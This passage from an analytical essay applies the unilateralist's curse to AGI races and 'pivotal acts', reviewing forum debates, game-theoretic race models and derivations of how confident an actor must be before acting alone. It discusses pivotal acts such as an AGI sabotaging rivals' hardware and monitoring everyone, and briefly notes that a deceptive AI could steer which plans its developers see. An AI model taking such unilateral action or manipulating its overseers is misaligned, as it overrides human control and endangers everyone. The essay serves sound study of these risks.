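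*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* offers a version of this reply. It argues that, unless AGI arrives very suddenly, a pivotal act will have to rely on fairly conventional methods, such as breaking into rivals' software and then monitoring everyone to prevent new projects. Such an act might fail or escalate to nuclear war. The post still concludes that the first groups to control an AGI will probably attempt one, because the spread of AGIs that can improve themselves looks so obviously disastrous. It puts some hope in a few AGI owners with similar values acting together.

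A participant in the discussion of Critch's post compared the situation to a burning building, where firefighters put out the fire first and ask for everyone's views later. The comparison works if everyone can see the fire, but the curse arises when well-informed people disagree about whether there is a danger, and the person most convinced of it is the one who acts.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the problems of acting unilaterally without comparing the alternatives. He wanted to know whether aiming for a unilateral act reduces the chance of extinction more than aiming for a multilateral one. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions. Yudkowsky told Critch to start with the vastly simpler task of getting gain-of-function research banned.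 This research gives pathogens new abilities in order to study them, and governments had not banned it despite knowing its dangers. Critch answered that he might not bet against Yudkowsky, but that giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive.

Wentworth later conceded that over the following year governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, although he still expected no ban.

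Wentworth may well be right that one actor can do this more easily than many. But acting alone makes bad acts easier as well as good ones, and the curse comes from that ease. A multilateral act is hard to arrange partly because so many people have to be convinced that it will help. That requirement would block some good acts, but also some terrible ones. Wentworth's figure compares only the chances of success, so it leaves out the mistaken acts that unilateral action would allow.

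Other commenters doubted that acting unilaterally would be easy. One asked what the team would do after melting the world's GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. A lasting act would seem to need an AI that could defeat all the world's armed forces, and the team might then have to govern. An AI that powerful would be harder to make safe, so a project that attempted more in order to secure the act's benefits would need stronger evidence that its AI was safe.

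Another commenter pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers apparently had the resources of two states and designed it for one known target, but by the commenter's estimate it destroyed perhaps 10 percent of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to reach every rival, including those with isolated networks, offline backups and spare processors in a warehouse.

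An AGI might still find a way despite these objections, but they show how a project might overestimate the act's benefits by valuing complete success and giving too little weight to partial failure. If an attack destroyed a tenth of the rivals' hardware, the race would go on with angrier and more frightened participants.

### When only one project is capable

The curse depends on selection among several actors, so it is a much weaker objection if only one project can perform a pivotal act. With one actor instead of five, the chance of a mistaken act falls from 58 percent to 16 percent. The project might still be wrong, but it would not be acting because it was the most optimistic of a group. Yudkowsky's own forecast, in which rivals catch up within two years, allows for a period when only one project could act.

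This is the best reply defenders of pivotal acts have, but it works only if the leader is far enough ahead. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely. A leader with an AGI but without that dominance could not perform the act yet, and others might catch up before it could.

It also matters why only one laboratory is able to act. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people can't undertake an initiative only because they earlier judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. They raise this as a difficulty about who should vote on an initiative, but it also applies to pivotal acts. If five laboratories could each have prepared for a pivotal act and four decided against it, only the fifth will be able to act, and it is the same laboratory that would have acted if all five had been ready. The selection happened earlier,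 when the other four decided not to prepare, just as it happens when the most cautious builders renounce AGI.

Speed could select for optimism too, even if no laboratory had thought about pivotal acts in advance. If builders that worry less about safety move faster, the first to reach a powerful AGI will tend to be one that worries too little. The size of the effect depends on how closely optimism and speed go together. Write ρ for the correlation between them across projects. If both are normally distributed, the fastest of ten projects will on average have overestimated its safety by

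1.54 × ρ

standard deviations. When ρ is zero, the leader is no more optimistic than anyone else and the reply succeeds. When ρ is 0.5, the leader's overestimate averages 0.77 standard deviations, or about nine months of safety work in the earlier example. Among five projects it would be 0.58 standard deviations, or seven months.

Nobody has measured ρ. Rendall and colleagues expect careless developers to be faster, and researchers who model AI races have often assumed the same. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions or ignore them. Following them costs more and slows a team down, while the risk of disaster grows with the number of times the winner has ignored them. The model makes the assumption precise but isn't evidence for it. Anthropic is among the leading developers despite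 its public worries about safety, which suggests that the correlation is not very strong.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of maximum private risk. According to the title, falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. If real builders behave in the same way, a project might skip safety work to catch up, even if it started out no more optimistic than its rivals. If it then took the lead, its AI would be less safe than if it had led from the beginning, and it would have a strong motive to believe that the skipped work had not mattered.

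Worry can also make a builder move fast. In Tan's model, the builders with most reason to hurry are those that fear a catastrophe and think their rivals' precautions are inferior. If one of them wins the race, the leader will have been selected for a low opinion of its rivals rather than for complacency about AI in general. That low opinion inflates its estimate of the benefit of stopping them and could also lead it to block launches that would have gone well. So a leader can be ahead because it misjudged either its own AI or everyone else's. The single-actor reply works best for a project that got ahead through money, talent or luck.

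Even that project would have to choose among many possible acts. If it considers ten equally good plans, and its errors about them are independent, it will overrate the plan that looks best by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of its error. The errors would not be fully independent, because a project that is wrong about its AI's obedience is wrong about all ten plans. But some of the error would differ from plan to plan, so the project would still favour the plan it had most overrated. The project would probably also rely on its AI to propose the plans, and a deceptive AI could choose which ten the project saw.

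## The case that the curse explains little about either side

Both cases so far trace disaster to an honest mistake, made either by a builder that underrates the danger or by the performer of a pivotal act that overrates its own AI. A third view is that such mistakes explain little. Builders may understand the danger and race anyway because each would lose by waiting. Or they may disagree about how dangerous AGI is and how much its benefits are worth, as people disagree about most large ventures.

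Shulman blamed competition and Barnett blamed disagreement when they argued in May 2025, in the comments under *What if we just didn't build AGI*.

### Shulman and Barnett

The post argued that builders face a coordination problem. They might all privately think it mad to race towards AGI without guarantees of safety, but nobody wants to urge caution while others rush ahead.

Barnett disputed this, using a model by the economist Chad Jones. In the model, AI brings faster growth along with some chance of extinction, and a society should stop pushing it further when the extra growth no longer justifies the extra risk. Barnett thinks real builders face much the same choice. A builder whose AI kills everyone dies too, along with its investors, whereas a factory that dumps its waste in a river can leave the harm to people downstream. The main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical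 breakthroughs, would also reach everyone, whichever laboratory came first. He concluded that if builders still seem to be racing, it is because they put different numbers on the growth and the risk.

Shulman replied that builders don't share what they compete for. Many of them fear a rival gaining immense power, and Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders might do with AGI. A company whose models are a few months out of date may also have to sell access at a loss while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent. So each builder has a strong motive to add a little to the risk its rivals already impose.

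Barnett thought Musk was an unusual case. Most senior executives, such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, seemed to him to want ordinary things like profits and market share, which would hardly justify a much higher risk of extinction. But Shulman's point about margins applies to ordinary profit-seekers too, and Barnett went on to concede that a slight lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, and that AI would probably advance more slowly without competition.

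He still denied that the best pace for society would be meaningfully slower than the actual one. He argued that export controls, tariffs and other forces already slow AI down, and that politicians who impose such measures get the credit while the whole world shares the cost. Shulman, for his part, does not consider AGI a mistake in itself. Although he puts the chance of disastrous outcomes at 10 percent or more, he would not want a permanent ban.

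They still disagreed about how far a builder's interests diverge from everyone else's, and neither of them estimated the gap. Barnett's main reason for thinking it small is weak, because builders share the harm of a catastrophe but bear only a tiny part of it. A founder might accept a 1 percent risk of death in exchange for a fortune, as plenty of people take risks like that, but this founder would also be accepting it on behalf of eight billion others, most of whom would gain far less.

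### Disagreement over facts and values

Barnett also wrote that the curse is worrying mainly when an initiative's true value is negative, and that it works in reverse when regulators can veto good projects. He described the dispute about AGI as "a rather ordinary disagreement over facts and values", in which other people think extinction is less likely or give more weight to the benefits.

He is right about negative value, but the curse arises from ordinary disagreement over facts. If builders' estimates of extinction risk range from 1 to 50 percent, some are badly wrong, and a builder with a low estimate is the most likely to launch.

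The model behind the unilateralist's curse assumes that all the actors want the same thing, so it doesn't cover disagreements over values. A builder that cares more than others about curing diseases soon, and less about people who have not been born, may launch first without having made any error.

How much the curse explains therefore depends on how much of the disagreement comes from error. Suppose five builders' ratings of a launch's value vary with a standard deviation of 1. If all the variation comes from errors about facts, the most favourable builder overestimates the value by 1.16 on average. If half the variance comes from differences in values, the average overestimate falls to 0.58, and if nine-tenths does, it falls to 0.12. In all three cases the most favourable builder decides for everyone, but better evidence would restrain it only to the extent that it was mistaken about the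 facts.

Nobody has measured this split for AGI builders. Barnett's argument holds only if most of the disagreement is about values, and he does not say how much of it he thinks is.

### How the catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan puts Shulman's point about incentives in its starkest form. In his model of two rivals, launching costs I, and a safe AGI is worth V to whoever launches first and nothing to the other. A launch is safe with probability p. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. A builder that launches first can expect

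pV − (1 − p)D − I

and a builder that lets its rival launch can expect

−(1 − p)D

because the catastrophe would hit it just the same. The difference between the two is pV − I, and D has disappeared. A builder does better by launching first whenever V is more than I/p, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Let I be 10, D be 100 and p be 0.7. Launching first is then better than following when V is above 14.3. If V is 30, for example, a builder expects to lose 19 if it launches and 30 if its rival launches instead, so it launches even though it understands the danger. Launching has a positive expected value for the builder only when V is above 57.1, and Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A planner who counted both builders' losses would launch only if V were above 100, and one who also counted everyone else's losses would require a still higher V.

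The saviour premium changes the first threshold. If a builder believes that its own launch would be safe with probability p_self and its rival's with probability p_rival, it prefers to go first once V exceeds

(I − D(p_self − p_rival)) / p_self

With p_self at 0.7 and p_rival at 0.6, the premium is 10. This cancels the cost of launching, so the threshold falls from 14.3 to 0. The table gives the value above which each kind of decision-maker would go ahead for each size of catastrophe.

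| Who decides | D = 50 | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder that thinks its rival equally safe | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Builder that thinks itself ten points safer | 7.1 | 0 | −14.3 |
| Builder with no rival | 35.7 | 57.1 | 100 |
| Planner counting both builders' losses | 57.1 | 100 | 185.7 |

Only the planner and the builder without a rival become more careful when the catastrophe is worse. When D is 200, the builder that thinks it is safer than its rival would launch an AGI whose own value is negative, just to keep the rival from launching.

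Tan's result depends on the assumption that if a builder waits, its rival will launch with the same chance of catastrophe. If nobody would launch instead, waiting would have no downside, D would count in full and the threshold would be 57.1. Tan defends the assumption by saying he is modelling the end of a race that has already begun, when each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Even then, a rival that launched a year later would have had another year for safety work, so by Tan's own assumptions its launch would be safer. That would make the premium smaller or negative.

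### Whether the saviour premium is the curse

Tan says the formula for the premium formalises the unilateralist's curse. But a builder may really be safer than its rival, and the formula does not include the number of actors. Tan expects D to cancel for any number of rivals, while the curse grows with each added rival.

The two overlap when a builder wrongly thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose builder A would launch safely with probability 0.7 and builder B with probability 0.6. If B knew this, it would let A go first unless V were above 33.3. But if B swaps the two probabilities, it will try to launch first whenever V is above 0. So when V is between 0 and 33.3, B will try to launch ahead of a safer rival because of an honest mistake, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues described.

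The example also shows that much of the danger would remain without the mistake. A builder that corrected for an imagined ten-point lead would raise its threshold from 0 to 14.3. To act as it would with no rival, it would have to raise the threshold to 57.1, which humility about its own judgement could not make it do. With these numbers, competition accounts for about three times as much of the gap as misplaced confidence does. Other numbers would give other ratios, but competition accounts for some of the gap whenever a launch might fail and the first mover takes everything.

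The two explanations also make different predictions about a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerted everyone to the danger. If builders race because they misjudge AGI, the evidence should reduce their errors and make them more careful. Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race, because a higher D cancels out, and that builders who think they are safer than their rivals would speed up.

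The remedies differ too. Tan wants to change what builders stand to gain or lose, which doesn't require them to revise their opinion of the danger. He proposes making builders deposit money that they forfeit if they launch without a safety certificate, although he concedes that nobody could post the full amount, which is twice the cost of global ruin. He also proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the winner's profits. In the example with D at 100, a share of about 43 percent would raise the launch threshold to the planner's 100.

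### Races in which nobody is mistaken

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016, well before Tan, and it did not use the curse. Bostrom also co-wrote the paper on the curse, the final version of which came out the same year. In the race model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Precautions reduce a team's chance of winning, and once one team succeeds the others stop, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. The teams skimp on safety because they want to win, and they skimp more when they know a lot about each other's progress.

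Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a competition in which every player ends up with a working product. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if anyone passes a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. In equilibrium all the players choose the same level, because a player that is more careful than the loosest one gives up an advantage without making anybody safer. Only the most reckless player, the one that values winning most, determines which levels can be equilibria.

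Polborn's reckless player cares more about winning than the others do, but has not underestimated the risk. All the players agree about the probability of catastrophe at each level. The outcome still looks very like the one in the argument that the least cautious builder decides for everyone, so an observer who saw the least cautious builder set the pace could not tell from that alone whether the builder was mistaken or ambitious.

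The number of builders might help distinguish the curse from the competition in Polborn's model. Under the curse, more actors always make a harmful launch more likely. In Polborn's model, the danger comes from having any rival at all, and it is generally worst with two players. When a player slightly loosens its restrictions, its chance of winning rises in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded field.

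By contrast, Polborn's next model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), has firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is likelier to reach AGI first but has less left to make it safe. If more firms share the same total resources, together they put more into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause doom. More builders can therefore increase the danger without anyone misjudging it, so counting them doesn't settle whether the curse applies.

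The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a smaller market, they expect to gain from achieving it. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that firms race in the larger market because a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it can also make AGI safer because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical size it raises the risk.

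These models show that builders can race recklessly even if none of them is mistaken. The economists assumed from the start that builders make no mistakes, so the models are not evidence that real builders make none.

### When shared danger restrains builders

In other models, the size of a catastrophe does make a difference, contrary to Tan's claim. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and can see what the other is doing. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium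 but racing by both firms is not.

Suppose that two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing to match it lowers their growth by five percentage points, so they are better off slowing down together if racing brings a risk of disaster of more than about 5 percent a year. That risk still matters to a firm deciding whether to pause, because pausing does not hand victory to its rival. The rival also wants to survive and knows that the first firm can start racing again.

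Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden, the harder pacing is to sustain.

States may have similar reasons for restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once they think the downsides of racing outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the paper describes countries deciding whether to begin a race, while he describes one already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a moratorium on superintelligence. If losing control would be harmful enough, each state does best to pause. If it would be less harmful,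 one state may pause while the state that is behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In all of these models except Tan's basic one, builders' beliefs about how dangerous AGI is make a difference, so the curse can still apply. Suppose the true yearly risk of disaster from racing is 8 percent, and a firm wants to pace only if it thinks the risk is above 5 percent. If the firms' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of three points, each firm has a 16 percent chance of wrongly preferring to race. The chance that at least one does is 29 percent with two firms and 58 percent with five. If one such firm is enough to break an agreement, self-interest sustains the agreement only while no firm is too optimistic.

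The curse therefore explains more when fear of a catastrophe is what keeps builders from racing than when they would race however dangerous they thought it was.

### Barnett's test

Barnett proposed a test of his view. If laboratories wanted to slow down but felt compelled to race, they would be moving as fast as they could while lobbying for measures to slow everyone down. In May 2025 he knew of no such lobbying.

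The builders have since changed their public position. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The blogger thezvi records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei, several of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's head of safety signed a letter of this kind.

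The proposals became more specific in November. According to The Next Web, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay's length. One builder's pause can have so small an effect only if when those capabilities arrive depends mostly on other things, such as its rivals' progress and the research it continues during the pause. A builder that wanted a real slowdown would need its rivals to join in, as Shulman's account predicts, and these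 builders are asking for that.

On its face, then, Barnett's prediction now favours Shulman. Still, making a public statement is much easier than lobbying for a binding law, and some critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. In the article from the Harris School of Public Policy, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point that firms may support regulation without being especially public-spirited, because common rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a firm with that motive is in the trap that Barnett doubted, so by his test its support would still count against his view. Its support would fit his view only if it came from a desire to shut out new competitors.

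The test is much less informative about the curse. A worried builder would ask for common limits whether its rivals were racing for profit or because they saw no danger. The rivals' motives would become clear only if someone offered them a fair agreement that everybody could verify. Builders trapped by competition should sign it, while a builder that honestly saw no danger would have no reason to.

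The support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk is some evidence that the heads of the largest American companies are not all going ahead because they fail to see the risk, but it isn't evidence about builders elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, soon after prominent scientists called for a ban in October 2025. Wu may think the danger is small, or he may think stopping would do Alibaba too much harm.

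### Pivotal acts without the curse

Incentives could also explain why somebody would perform a pivotal act. The leaders Shulman describes want AGI partly because they fear what their rivals would do with it, and a successful pivotal act would give whoever performed it power over all their rivals. A project might go ahead to gain that power, even if it judged the benefits to the world correctly. Asking it to lower its estimate of those benefits would then achieve little.

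Differences in values could also explain some of the dispute between supporters and opponents of pivotal acts. Two people might agree that the default risk is 50 percent and that a pivotal act would halve it, yet one might reject the act because she thinks no company is entitled to take control of everyone's future, even to save lives. Since their estimates match, neither would need to be mistaken for them to disagree.

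Most of the argument about pivotal acts is over matters of fact, namely how likely AGI is to kill everyone and whether those performing the act could control their own AGI. So someone who sees the dispute about AGI as an ordinary one should still worry about who gets to act on it.

If incentives drive the race, though, stopping it might not require an actual attack. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals for holding the United States and China to an agreement by letting each threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. A state that expected to lose its hardware would gain nothing by racing, and the threat could work even on a state that saw no danger in AGI. However, each state would have to judge for itself whether the other was cheating, and one that overestimated its rival's progress might attack even though the rival had kept the agreement.

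## How confident an actor must be before acting alone

An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by raising the threshold that its estimate of an action's value must pass before it acts, much as a careful bidder lowers a bid in case they have overestimated what the item is worth. A builder about to launch and a project about to perform a pivotal act could both do this without consulting anyone. How far they should raise the threshold depends on how many others could have acted and why those others have not.

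### Deriving the threshold

Suppose two laboratories could each carry out the same initiative. If one is going to act anyway, the other's decision makes no difference. A laboratory's decision matters only if its rival holds back, so it should ask what the initiative is worth in that case. The rival's estimate must then have fallen below its threshold for acting, which is evidence against the initiative even if the two laboratories have never communicated.

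The earlier calculations took the true value, V*, as given and showed how often actors would misjudge it. A real actor doesn't know V*, so it needs a prior, or starting belief, about how good such an initiative is likely to be. Bostrom and colleagues assume a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an error in each actor's estimate that also has variance 1. Because the variances are equal, an actor should give the prior and its estimate equal weight, so one whose estimate is 0.4 should put the value at 0.2. If it is the only actor, it should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0.

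With N actors, the best threshold T is the one at which an actor whose estimate only just reaches it would be indifferent, after allowing for everyone else's restraint:

E[V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T] = 0

Bostrom and colleagues find T by maximising the group's expected result, which comes to the same thing. The calculation runs through every possible value v. It weights each by how likely v was beforehand, how likely it would make the actor's own estimate come out at T, and how likely it would make all the others fall short of T. Write m for the mean of the prior, φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative distribution function. The condition becomes:

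∫ v φ(v − m) φ(T − v) Φ(T − v)^(N−1) dv = 0

For two actors it reduces to something easier to read:

(m + T)/2 = 0.408 × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (T − m)/2.449

The left side is the actor's best guess from its own evidence, and the right side is the amount to subtract because the other actor held back. When m is 0, the two sides are equal at a T of 0.54, where the best guess is 0.27 and the subtraction reduces it to 0. Bostrom and colleagues give thresholds of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. For five, the condition gives 1.13.

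Shading greatly reduces the chance that someone takes a harmful action. If the action's true value, V*, is −1 and each of five actors goes ahead only when their estimate exceeds 1.13, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 8 percent, compared with 58 percent when each acts on any estimate above zero. The drawback is modest, since at least one actor still goes ahead 95 percent of the time when V* is +1.

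The decisive actor learns something only by combining its own estimate with the knowledge that the others were lower. A highest estimate of 0.3 among five actors suggests a bad initiative, but a highest estimate of 3 could easily come from a good one. Having the highest estimate is not evidence by itself, since one of the five must have it whether the initiative is good or terrible. One formula in the working paper conditions only on having the highest estimate, so taken literally it gives back the prior unchanged.

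The thresholds also assume that everyone shades. If one of two actors goes ahead on any estimate above zero, the other should raise its own threshold from 0.54 to 0.84, because the decision of such a willing actor to hold back is stronger evidence against the initiative. For an initiative with V* of −1, the chance that somebody acts is 29 percent if neither shades, 19 percent if only one does and 12 percent if both do. The careful actor can reduce the risk on its own, but most of the remaining risk comes from the other actor.

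### Adding the default risk

A pivotal act is worth more when the default risk is higher, so if everyone agrees that the risk is high, the mean of everyone's prior rises. Bostrom and colleagues worked out only the case where the mean is 0. The other two columns in the table are new, unpublished calculations from the same condition. The percentages give the probability that the act is beneficial, as judged by an actor exactly at the threshold using only its own evidence.

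| Actors able to act | Prior mean −1 | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (50%) | 0 (50%) | −1.00 (50%) |
| 2 | 1.26 (57%) | 0.54 (65%) | −0.10 (74%) |
| 5 | 1.62 (67%) | 1.13 (79%) | 0.73 (89%) |

A worse default lowers the threshold in every row, as people who favour pivotal acts would expect. With a prior mean of +1, a lone actor should go ahead even if its own evidence is somewhat unfavourable, down to an estimate of −1. But adding other actors raises the threshold more than it would with a prior mean of 0. A second actor raises it by 0.90, to −0.10, instead of by 0.54, and with five actors the increase is 1.73 instead of 1.13.

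The correction grows because restraint is more surprising when everyone expected the act to be good. If two projects both believe that the world will probably end without a pivotal act, and one could perform the act but doesn't, that project must have found something seriously wrong with it. The other project would learn little from this restraint if both had expected the act to be bad.

In a more dangerous world, an actor needs less favourable evidence to act, but it must be more confident that acting is beneficial. Two actors with a prior mean of 0 should each require 65 percent confidence. With a prior mean of +1, the threshold rises to 74 percent for two actors and 89 percent for five. An actor with that prior who went ahead at 60 percent, reasoning that the odds were favourable and time was short, would be making the mistake the curse describes.

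Using a lone actor's threshold does the most harm when the default looks worst. Suppose five actors share a prior mean of +1, but the act's true value is −1. If each uses the threshold of −1 that would suit a lone actor, the chance that at least one of them acts is 97 percent. With the corrected threshold of 0.73, it is 19 percent. That is still high because all five share the same mistaken prior, which raising the threshold does not correct.

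All this assumes that the actors agree the default risk is high, but AGI builders disagree about that. A project that believes the risk is high should treat that belief as part of its own estimate and apply the full correction to it. If it treats the belief as shared, it will lower its threshold in the two-actor case from 0.54 to −0.10 because of an opinion that its rival may have considered and rejected. This is probably the most important practical point in the calculation for pivotal acts, because the default risk is the largest part of the estimate and the part people disagree about most.

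### Whether a bad default favours gambles

Jan Kulveit and Rob Bensinger argued about the default risk in 2022, in the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought that people who considered doom very likely would naturally favour acts that increase the variance of outcomes. He thought even slightly more optimistic people would be much less keen, especially when nobody could describe the range of outcomes from such an act.

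The arithmetic supports him. An act that leaves humanity a 10 percent chance of survival doubles its chances if the default risk is 95 percent, but halves them if the default risk is 80 percent.

Bensinger agreed with the general point but thought it misdescribed pivotal acts, which he did not see as desperate gambles. He compared a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock, because he believed that a good outcome requires several specific things to go right and that some pivotal act was likely to be among them.

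Kulveit also suspected that the dispute came from a deeper difference. He thought Bensinger and others at MIRI expected sudden jumps almost everywhere, both in AI's abilities and in the ways the world might be saved, whereas he expected many small changes to add up. Bensinger denied having a general tendency to expect jumps. He said he expected AGI to arrive suddenly because it would be a new invention, and that the need for a quick act followed from that. Kulveit gave acts planned as pivotal acts a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution, while Bensinger put the chance that a pivotal process would be what saved the future, if it was saved, at 2 to 5 percent.

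The threshold depends less on how risky the act is than on how well anyone can estimate the risk. The condition above concerns expected value, so a well-understood gamble needs no higher a threshold than a safe plan with the same expected value. The threshold rises when estimates are less accurate. In the two-actor case with a prior mean of +1, an actor should go ahead only if its best guess of the act's value is at least 0.45. If the errors were half as large, 0.29 would be enough.

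Bensinger's comparison would therefore reduce how confident an actor must be before acting alone, if people could tell which plan would work. But he argued only that such a plan probably exists. A project that had to choose among untested plans would estimate their value about as badly as Kulveit feared.

### Why acting on one's own judgement is not an equilibrium

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, formalizes the same reasoning with game theory, adapting a 1998 analysis of juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. When a conviction needs a unanimous vote, a juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and she should take that into account. Similarly, holding back from a dangerous initiative prevents it only if every actor holds back.

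In the post's example, a group of scientists has accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is correct with probability p. They all want the same outcome, they cannot talk to each other, and the discovery becomes public if any one of them writes it up.

Suppose that everyone follows their own signal. A scientist with a favourable signal is decisive only if the other n − 1 all had unfavourable ones. One of those cancels her own, which leaves n − 2 against publication, so the probability that publishing is good is

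1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

With five scientists and signals that are right 75 percent of the time, this comes to under 4 percent, so she should stay silent whatever her own signal was. Following one's own signal is therefore not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing theirs alone).

Everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium either. If the others would have kept quiet regardless, their silence is not evidence about their signals. A scientist with a favourable signal is then back to 75 percent confidence and should publish. But the others can reason in the same way, which makes their silence informative again and restores the original reason not to publish.

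The scientists reach an equilibrium only if they randomise. In the equilibrium the post describes, scientists with unfavourable signals stay silent, and those with favourable signals publish with some probability. At that probability, the others' silence is just informative enough to make a scientist with a favourable signal indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If signals are 75 percent accurate, the probability is about 15 percent with fifteen scientists and about 43 percent with five.

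A reader of the post found this odd, because someone who thinks a proposition 51 percent likely should bet on it every time, not 51 percent of the time. Randomising makes sense here because the signals are crude. A scientist who sees only "favourable" or "unfavourable" cannot reserve publication for very favourable evidence, and randomising is a substitute. Where estimates vary continuously, as in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, actors can use the raised threshold instead.

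The table applies the post's formulas to groups of five and fifteen whose members are each right 75 percent of the time. Its last column averages the rates of the two kinds of mistake, since publication is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Rule | Harmful discovery published | Useful discovery withheld | Mistaken overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, each follows own signal | 76% | 0.1% | 38% |
| Five, randomising | 43% | 14% | 29% |
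| Five, majority vote | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fifteen, each follows own signal | 99% | under 0.1% | 49% |
| Fifteen, randomising | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| Fifteen, majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |

As a group of rational scientists grows, the chance that one of them publishes a harmful discovery levels off at about 42 percent, whereas with naive scientists it approaches 100 percent. According to the post, this corrects informal discussions, which often present the curse as a problem for altruists in general, when it affects only those who act on their own impressions.

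The improvement still leaves a great deal of harm. Five or fifteen careful reasoners acting separately make more mistakes than one would if the others left the decision to that person. Together they hold far more information, but they learn very little of it from one another's silence. The post calls rational unilateralists "rather lousy" compared with a group that votes.

The results also depend on how the scientists weigh the two kinds of mistake. If they thought the default disastrous, they might want to publish even if the chance that publishing was good were only 10 percent. A lone scientist would then publish whatever her signal. In a group of five, she should never publish on an unfavourable signal, and should publish on a favourable one 88 percent of the time. Even with this correction, a harmful discovery would get out 71 percent of the time. As with the thresholds, a worse default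 makes the correction larger and the outcome riskier.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) gives a more general proof that when identical actors have a common goal but cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is always an equilibrium. No actor who cares about the common good can improve the outcome by departing from it alone, so actors do not have to be coerced into shading.

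Armstrong adds that where the best strategy involves randomising, the equilibrium is weak, meaning that a single actor can change its random choices without making the expected result any worse. If one of the five scientists published on every favourable signal, the group would still be mistaken 29 percent of the time, but the figure would rise to 31 percent if two did so and 38 percent if all five did. He also notes that a group might do better by giving its members different roles, as in the last row of the table, but to assign roles they would have to communicate, which the model doesn't allow.

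Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could carry out such calculations, because human reasoning is limited and real initiatives are hard to place on a single scale of value. But a crude version may be enough. An actor that knows only that several others could have acted, and that none did, can still demand much stronger evidence than it would if no one else could have acted. Experiments could test whether people lower their estimates to allow for the curse in practice.

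### Why the others have held back

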